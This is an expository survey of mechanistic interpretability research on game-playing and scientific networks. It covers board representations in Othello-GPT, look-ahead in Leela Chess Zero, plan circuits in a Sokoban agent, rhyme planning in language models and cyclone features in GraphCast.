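Othello-GPT is an 8-layer transformer with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. Its input is a list of squares such as "C5, C6, ...", which doesn't show who made each move or which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to play legally rather than well. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four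 possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

### Finding and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

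They then tested whether the model uses this representation. They picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe detected a different disc there, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the representation causally affects the model's predictions, since the model can't have memorised the legal moves for boards it had never encountered.

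In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, classifying each square as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75% with the old ones. The edits also became simpler, since adding one direction to the residual stream at each layer was enough to flip a disc. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

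### One square over two moves

Suppose a black disc sits on C3 and the next move doesn't flip it. The disc is "mine" before the move, when it is Black's turn, and "yours" afterwards, when it is White's turn. Let m be the activation along the model's mine/yours direction for this square, simplified to +1 or −1.

| Disc on C3 | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine, m = +1 | Yours, m = −1 |
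| White | Yours, m = −1 | Mine, m = +1 |

The value of m reverses after every move, although the color stays the same. Knowing whose turn it is does not help a linear probe. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The probe computes

score = wm + up + b

and the score has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc require w + u + b > 0 and −w − u + b > 0, which add up to b > 0. The two cases with a white disc require −w + u + b < 0 and w − u + b < 0, which add up to b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four. A non-linear probe can approximate the product m × p, which is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

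The activations therefore contained the colors, but only as a product of two variables. The linear probes still reached 75% to 80% accuracy because empty squares are easy to identify. A square is empty until someone plays on it, and it never becomes empty again.

Relative labels suit the game because the rules are the same for both players, so the model can reuse one computation for both. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. They warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. This warning applies to every kind of network, since a linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

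### How much a probe's accuracy is worth

Even a successful probe is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the answer is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what simple facts about the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The share of the possible gain that a probe recovers is

U = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

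For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. To set the floor, Garg trained classifiers on who had played on each square and how long ago, without simulating flips. These inputs describe the board as if discs never changed color.

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
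| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

An accuracy of 0.74 is higher than the 0.46 that comes from always guessing "empty", but lower than the accuracy from ignoring flips altogether, so it gives no evidence that the model computes flips. The linear probe with relative labels recovers 92% of the possible gain, which is strong evidence that the model does compute them.

Garg's floor is also stricter than a comparison with an untrained network. Li and colleagues' linear probes beat the untrained network by about six percentage points, but their best accuracy, 79.6%, is roughly what Garg's classifiers achieved without any flips. The studies used different data and probes, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that an untrained network can be too weak a control on its own.

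The result depends on what the floor includes. When Garg used only the move number and the square's position, the floor fell to 0.62, and even the linear black/white probe recovered 33% of the gain. A floor that approximated flips would be higher than 0.80. Garg also trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, so the 45% for the non-linear probe is probably too low.

The same problem affects scientific models. Garg probed scGPT, one of the single-cell models that Kendiukhov studied, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The probe explained 81% of the variance in one dataset and 57% in another, while a simple measure of how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced explained 60% in the first and only 13% in the second. The probe recovered 57% and 52% of the possible gain over that measure, so the model did about equally well on both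 datasets despite the gap in raw scores.

### Many local rules

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT has and uses a board representation, but not how it computes one. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence for many small rules instead of one general procedure. For example, if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, one circuit shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is wrong if B4 or C4 already belonged to the player who moved, and later layers then have to correct it.

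The model seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0) identified 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs just flipped. A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most four, such as "is D1 yours?" The paths that lead to high activation can be read as rules. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%).

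Replacing these neurons with their trees preserved most of the model's accuracy, while removing them reduced it sharply. Singh and colleagues then removed only the neurons for one pattern that makes a particular move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons' effects are therefore fairly specific, but the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases, so other components must contribute.

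Some of those components don't follow local rules. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which describes circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move. The model may also have more than one way to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often finished computing the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation in this phase still changed the predictions, so the model was still using it.

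Local rules are compatible with a board representation, because the model may use them to compute the board and to act on it. They also don't show that training failed to find a neater algorithm. Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that the obvious procedure updates the board one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, while the model has only 8 layers. A transformer also can't feed the board it has computed after one move back into its early layers to process the next. It therefore has to do much of the work in parallel, and even a systematic algorithm may look like a collection of separate checks when it runs that way. Lin and colleagues could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules.

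### Other language models and chess

The result holds in more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They concluded that the models learned the layout of the board as well as how to play, and found that the board features were very similar across models. All seven are transformers, so the study didn't test whether other architectures would learn the same features.

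Chess is a more difficult case. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human games, written as text and read one character at a time. Linear probes with relative labels identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. Karvonen then removed a piece from the model's internal board by subtracting the piece's direction. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from about 41% to up to 92%, since the unedited model often tried to move the missing piece.

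Human games also let the model learn about the players' skill, which is absent from random games. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction raised the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that after random moves, the model predicts the moves of weak players, and that the added direction counteracts this.

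Because researchers know the true board, they can also use these models to test sparse autoencoders. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them on coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for each fact, such as "there is a knight on F3", averaged over all the facts. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be recovered from features that are right at least 95% of the time when active.

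| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders found learned structure, but the gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that individual features rarely matched single facts about the board. For example, a feature for a common arrangement of pieces can reliably indicate that several squares are occupied but miss most of the other positions in which those squares are occupied. Linear probes scored higher on both measures, as supervised methods also do in language models.

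Autoencoders can still help when there are no labels. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to detect illegal moves in Othello from unusual changes in the activations between consecutive moves. The AUROC was about 0.68 on the activations themselves and 0.75 with the best of eight types of autoencoder.

### From a closed game to language

Othello-GPT shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can build and use a representation of something its input never describes directly. This refutes the claim that such training can only produce surface statistics. It does not show whether a particular language model has a comparable representation of a particular subject, and Othello differs from language in ways that make a positive result more likely.

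The moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, and the model needs the board state to predict which moves are legal. Text, by contrast, omits most details of the situation it describes, and a language model can often predict the next word without representing the full situation. The Othello board also has only 64 squares, each with three possible states. Lin and colleagues worry that Othello-GPT is too large for its task and has enough capacity to memorise many rules, whereas a smaller model might have to store features in superposition, as researchers believe language models do.

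The training data matter too. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. When two different openings led to the same board, the model could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Ordinary text is more like the championship games than the random ones, because people choose what to write and never write most possible sequences. But Karvonen's chess results suggest that human games can be enough for a model to learn the board state when there are more than a hundred times as many.

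The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT to support his conclusion that "LLMs build world models" and, with qualifications, the idea that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines this claim. It accepts that the experiments establish more than a correlation, but argues that calling the representation a world model does not justify attributing understanding to the model. If "understanding" just means using such a representation within one domain, the evidence supports saying that Othello-GPT understands Othello.

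Claims about language models therefore need their own tests, and Garg's results differed between the world and a single city. Earlier work had found that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from Llama-2. Garg tested how much of this the spelling of the names could explain. For places around the world, spelling alone explained 61% of the variance, but the probes explained 88% to 91%, so the model does seem to represent geography at that scale. For places within New York City, spelling explained 33%, while the probes explained 22% in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one, which is no evidence of an internal map of the city.

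## Leela Chess Zero and Sokoban agents: planning ahead

Othello-GPT must infer the current board from a list of moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) receives the current board as input, so researchers can study whether it represents future moves.

The full Leela Chess Zero engine searches many possible continuations and plays the move it has explored most. A neural network guides this search, and the part that suggests moves, called the policy network, can also play alone by choosing its top suggestion. Any look-ahead must then happen within a single pass through the network.

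*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network has one token for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. Its output layer scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square).

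Leela's training makes it plausible that the network looks ahead. The network was trained on games that an earlier version of Leela played against itself, to match the results of that version's search. It therefore had to predict in one pass what the search found by examining many continuations.

### Patching a future move

Jenner and colleagues used Lichess puzzles, which are positions with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the starting player's second. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also removed those that Leela got wrong, because it might be following a different line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

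In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect whether it plays the knight move.

Activation patching requires a second, slightly different board. The researchers generated many small random changes to the board and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. This focused the experiment on what Leela computes and the weaker network does not. They then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

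In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

The most important square also changed with depth, from the altered square in the early layers to the third move's target in the middle layers and the first move's target in the late layers. The second move's target had no comparable effect, possibly because the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

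### Heads that connect present and future moves

The patching result could also mean that h4 is simply an important square on the current board, so Jenner and colleagues looked for how information from the third move reaches the first. One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. It often attends from the first move's target square to the third move's, so it carries information from a later move back to an earlier one.

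The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. Setting only the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Out of 360 heads, the researchers found 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. These patterns are not very surprising, because the network's input already encodes which squares a piece can reach from each square. The researchers got more informative evidence by intervening on the heads. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, except back to the square the rook came from. In 60% of the puzzles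 they tested, this lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or to a random square, had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe with the same form as an attention score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

Here h₁ is the vector of the first move's target square, h_y is the vector of a candidate square y, and U and V are learned matrices. The probe predicts that the third move's target is the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Garg's Othello results suggest that a random network can be too weak a control, so the interventions are better evidence than the probe. Together, the probe and the interventions are strong evidence that Leela represents and uses future moves in these puzzles, though they don't reveal the complete algorithm.

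### How far ahead, and how many lines

The puzzles are not typical chess positions. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) separated puzzles by which moves share a target square and found large differences between the groups. Head L12H12 was most important when the first two moves landed on one square and the third on another. When all three squares were different, no single head had a strong effect.

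Cruz also tested longer sequences. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles, though much more in some than in others. A probe predicted the seventh move's target square somewhat better from Leela than from a random network, but its accuracy was low. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to reach its limit around the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth. L12H12 also responded to similar patterns of captures at different points in the sequence, which suggests that Leela reuses the same mechanism at different depths.

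Cruz tested whether Leela compares alternatives using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about 50%. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if the network weighs both lines. Cruz cautions that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

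### Adapting the logit lens to chess

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to see which move the same network would choose after each layer. They had to adapt it because Leela normalises its residual stream differently from most recent language models. If x is a token's vector and f is the computation of an attention or MLP step, the two designs are roughly:

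Most recent language models: x ← x + f(norm(x))

Leela: x ← norm(x + f(x))

In most language models, skipping a step leaves its input x unchanged, so researchers can pass x straight to the output layer. In Leela, every step also rescales x, so Sandmann and colleagues set the update f to zero in all later steps but kept the normalisations, apart from their learned offsets. They passed all 64 vectors to the output layer, whereas predicting the next word in a language model requires only one token's vector.

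They then had the versions play one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, with layers counted from 0.

| Output taken after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Strength barely rises between layers 5 and 11, then more than doubles. The larger increase begins at the layer where attention head L12H12 carries information back from the third move. This timing fits the look-ahead account, but those layers also do many other things.

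The network's ranking of moves also has almost no correlation with its final ranking until the last few layers, so it doesn't choose a move early and gradually strengthen that choice. Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, found a different pattern in a language model trained on written chess games, where early layers already ranked the final layer's top moves highly. But they tested only openings, and their model predicts likely moves rather than good ones, so the difference may have little to do with look-ahead.

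### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

In some puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the full network plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They included a puzzle only if the network also gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

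A few of the forgotten puzzles could have been solved by luck, since checking 15 layers gives the network many chances to be right. Early layers tend to favour captures and middle layers tend to favour checks, and both are often the right move in puzzles. But 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last attention step, so in those cases the final MLP must have changed the answer.

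The look-ahead mechanism also worked much as it did in solved puzzles. The third move's target was again unusually important, and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the key attention weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still ranked first one layer before the end, cutting that weight removed the move from first place 29.9% of the time. Look-ahead through this head was therefore necessary for some of the lost solutions, while others must have had additional support.

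The network usually replaced a forcing move with a safer one. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, but the network played a quiet move in 68.3%. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues used the evaluation terms of an older version of Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's king. A layer's preference for a concept c is

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after move m) − c(before)]

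where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, its preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while later ones increasingly favoured safety.

The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. The best intervention, which made layer 13 put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate, more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

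This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that steering merely uncovers solutions the network had already found. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, and the published figures imply that these made up nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles. Steering probably helps partly because it makes the network more aggressive, and aggressive moves are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. Steering also caused 129 new failures.

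Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar failure in a newer Leela network. They used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that reproduce an MLP's output from its input through a few active features, and a comparable tool for attention. In one position, a queen move was immediate checkmate, but the network gave it only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to a defence involving another pawn. This is only one example, but it agrees with the earlier finding and comes from a different method.

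### What a discovered algorithm predicts

In roughly 2,000 of the forgotten puzzles, Leela misses a checkmate that takes two of the player's own moves, so the look-ahead results don't imply that it will find every such checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism affects the output, but other influences are stronger in these positions.

Experiments can't reveal this problem if they include only successes, as in Jenner and colleagues' work on chess and Pomerants and colleagues' work on protein repeats. To predict a network's behaviour in general, researchers also need to measure how often the mechanism determines the output on inputs they did not select for success.

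A wrong answer also does not prove that the network failed to compute the right one. Sandmann and colleagues cite language models whose middle layers contain a correct answer that late layers replace when the prompt contains false examples.

Leela's training target did not cause the forgetting either. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network had probably never encountered these positions in training, and it defaulted to cautious play that works well in most games. Deleting the last layer would not solve the problem, because that layer adds about 600 Elo points, as the table above shows.

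### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, without a separate model for simulating its moves.

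The Sokoban agent is a recurrent convolutional network with three layers and no attention heads. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move, the agent runs all three layers three times, and the researchers call each of these passes a tick. Its memory carries over to the next move, so it can keep working on the same plan.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as an option for both. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that was blocked.

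When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, the extra computation made its predicted plan more accurate. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of a similar agent, reports that *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the agent often paused by itself for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changed faster during those pauses.

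To test whether the plan guides the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and a movement direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Directions from random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. In the first layer, the box intervention worked 56.2% of the time, against 31.5% for random directions, so the evidence for box plans is weaker there.

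### Channels and kernels that extend a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of how the agent builds its plans. They could read the plan without a probe because many of the network's 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) stand for a direction. If a "right" channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box right from that square.

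Researchers classified 59 of the Sokoban agent's channels as path channels, which hold the routes of boxes and of the agent. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

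Changing the box channels also redirected the agent slightly more reliably than earlier probes for box movement did (86.3% against 82.5%). The gap was larger for the agent's own movement (53.2% against 20.7%). Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they put some weight on channels that correlate with the plan but do not control it.

The network builds its plan using convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that connect each square to its neighbours. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a row and its target is in column 5. For the box to get there, "right" must be active in columns 2, 3 and 4. One set of kernels starts at the box and extends this activation to the right, one square at a time. Another starts beside the target and extends the activation to the left, until the two segments meet. Separate kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so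 the agent tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

If there is a wall in column 5 instead, the network puts a negative activation in column 4, because a push to the right is impossible there. The backward kernels carry this negative value to columns 3 and 2, which removes the plan and lets another route emerge. When two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions inhibit one another until only the strongest stays active. When the researchers removed these inhibitory connections, both plans stayed active.

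This explanation is much more complete than the one we have for Leela, though the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. As with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the convolutional weights have a spatial layout that researchers can interpret directly. The explanation also led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when the researchers multiplied the plan-extension kernels by 1.4 to sustain longer paths. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

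The agent tends to take short routes because a short path connects to its target sooner. The training reward penalises each step, and the agent's learned mechanism produces roughly the behaviour this penalty encourages without representing the penalty itself.

### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but to complete a rhyming couplet it must end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

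The researchers used a transcoder that spans all the model's layers and has 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line changed to "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the features affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Steering worked only at the line break. In 25 other poems, they injected a planned word, such as "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some features.

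Later studies tested open models and reached conflicting conclusions. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for one rhyme from the average for another and added the difference at the end of the first line. This changed both the final rhyme and the words before it, and they call implicit planning a universal mechanism. But they steered each model at whichever position worked best, either the line break or the last word of the first line. Steering at the last word may only change what the model has to rhyme with, which would not show that it has chosen an ending.

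In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the line break and the last word of the first line separately in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break. However, patching the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Patching the best layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the probes therefore found information at the line break that the models did not use there.

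Model size may matter too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered rhyme features and checked how soon the second line changed. In models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, steering changed the words before the rhyme no more than random sampling did, but in models with 8 or 14 billion it changed them more. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if a representation causes both the later word and the context that leads to it. By this standard, some models plan "an accountant", because removing the feature for "accountant" changes the "an" before it. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

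So the evidence supports planned rhymes in some language models, while the claim that all of them plan depends on a loose definition.

### Shared content, different construction

In the strongest cases from each domain, the network represents a future step before taking it, and changing that representation changes what the network does now.

| | Leela | Sokoban agent | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
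| Future step | The player's later moves | Later movements of boxes and the agent | Candidate rhyme words |
| Where the network stores it | Target squares of those moves | Squares along the route | The line break |
| Causal test | Patching a later move's square makes the best first move less likely | Adding plan directions sends the agent along a longer route | Injecting a word changes the line and its ending |
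| How the plan forms | Attention heads connect the squares of different moves | Kernels extend routes from both ends | Rhyme features activate candidate words |

Some of the differences follow from the task. Leela and the Sokoban agent have internal activations for every square, so they can store a future move at the square where it will happen. A language model has no token yet for a word it has not written, so it has to store its plan for that word at an earlier token.

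All three networks may also represent more than one option at a time, but researchers have traced the choice between options to particular weights only in the Sokoban agent. For Leela, they have good evidence that the alternatives affect one another, but no comparable account of how the network selects one.

The circuits in Leela and Gemma-3-27B are the closest match, because both use attention heads to move the relevant information. Ma and Rui found that five heads in Gemma accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching the whole line break. Three of these attend almost entirely from the line break to the last word of the first line. They carry a constraint forward from existing text, whereas Leela's L12H12 carries information back from a move that hasn't been played, so in Trott's terms the two sets of heads don't do the same job.

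The networks also have different amounts of time to plan. Leela must finish planning within 15 layers, while the Sokoban agent can improve its plan by running the same layers again. A language model makes a new pass for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it can choose the rhyme early and work out the rest of the line as it writes.

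## GraphCast and other physics models: weather features

Chess and Sokoban have a few fixed rules, so researchers can work out what a correct plan would be. Physicists also know many of the equations that govern the atmosphere, but a network can forecast the weather without using them. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, learned from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. It makes longer forecasts by using its own predictions as input.

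### A network without attention or words

GraphCast is a graph network, not a transformer. An encoder maps the weather onto a mesh of 40,962 points, called nodes, that covers the globe. Sixteen layers then update the nodes, and a decoder turns the result back into temperatures, winds and pressures. Each node i has a vector vᵢ of 512 numbers, which every layer updates roughly as follows:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + N(vᵢ, Σⱼ M(eᵢⱼ, vᵢ, vⱼ))

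The small network M computes a message to node i from each connected node j, using a vector eᵢⱼ for the edge between them. A second small network, N, combines the messages. Because each layer adds its output to vᵢ, the node vectors work much like a residual stream. The edges carry information between nodes, as attention heads do between tokens, but they are fixed, so a node can't receive information directly from the site of a distant storm unless an edge connects them.

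In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the node vectors after layer 8. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, with 32 active per node.

These features were difficult to label because the only evidence was a map of each feature's activations at each moment, with no text to read. Physicists also don't agree on what counts as a coherent structure in a moving fluid. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore looked for features whose activations followed familiar cycles, and compared others with existing records of ice and storms.

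On average, the features' activity peaked at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half-day period arises because a feature for daytime conditions can be active over one part of the globe and then over the opposite part 12 hours later. Individual features followed the tropical rain belt, hot deserts and rainforests in daylight.

Two features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year, although ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation. I think the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because sea ice grows and shrinks every year, and any polar feature that follows temperature or sunlight would track it fairly well. A better test would remove the average seasonal cycle and check whether the features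 still distinguish years with unusually little ice.

### A cyclone feature and its score

For tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used maps on which volunteers had outlined storms. They trained a separate logistic probe on each feature to predict whether a node lay inside a cyclone. The best feature had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

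Only about one node in 10,000 was inside a cyclone, so an F1 score of 0.48, which would be poor for a common event, is a stronger result here. Suppose there are 1,000 cyclone nodes among 10 million others. A probe that finds 480 of them and wrongly flags 520 other nodes has a precision and a recall of 0.48, so its F1 is also 0.48. It misses over half the cyclone nodes but wrongly flags only about one in 19,000 of the other nodes. Flagging every node would give an F1 of 0.0002, and flagging none would be 99.99% accurate but find no cyclones.

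The neuron may still contain information about cyclones despite its score of 0.01. A neuron that flagged 90% of the cyclone nodes and 2% of the others would also score about 0.01, because its false alarms would outnumber the cyclone nodes 200 to one. Sparse features have an advantage on this measure because they are exactly zero almost everywhere. The gap was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, where the best neuron scored 0.30 and beat one of the autoencoders. For blocking, in which a stationary weather system holds up the normal flow, no feature scored above 0.1.

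The cyclone feature reappears in other autoencoders, though not always in the same form. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders with different seeds on each of GraphCast's 16 layers. At layer 8, the best feature's typical F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, using a slightly different definition. In one autoencoder, it scored 0.308 higher than the second-best feature, while in another the two were almost equal. Information about a storm's position and pressure was usually spread over several features. The autoencoders therefore consistently show that GraphCast represents cyclones in a few directions, but not that it has one particular cyclone feature.

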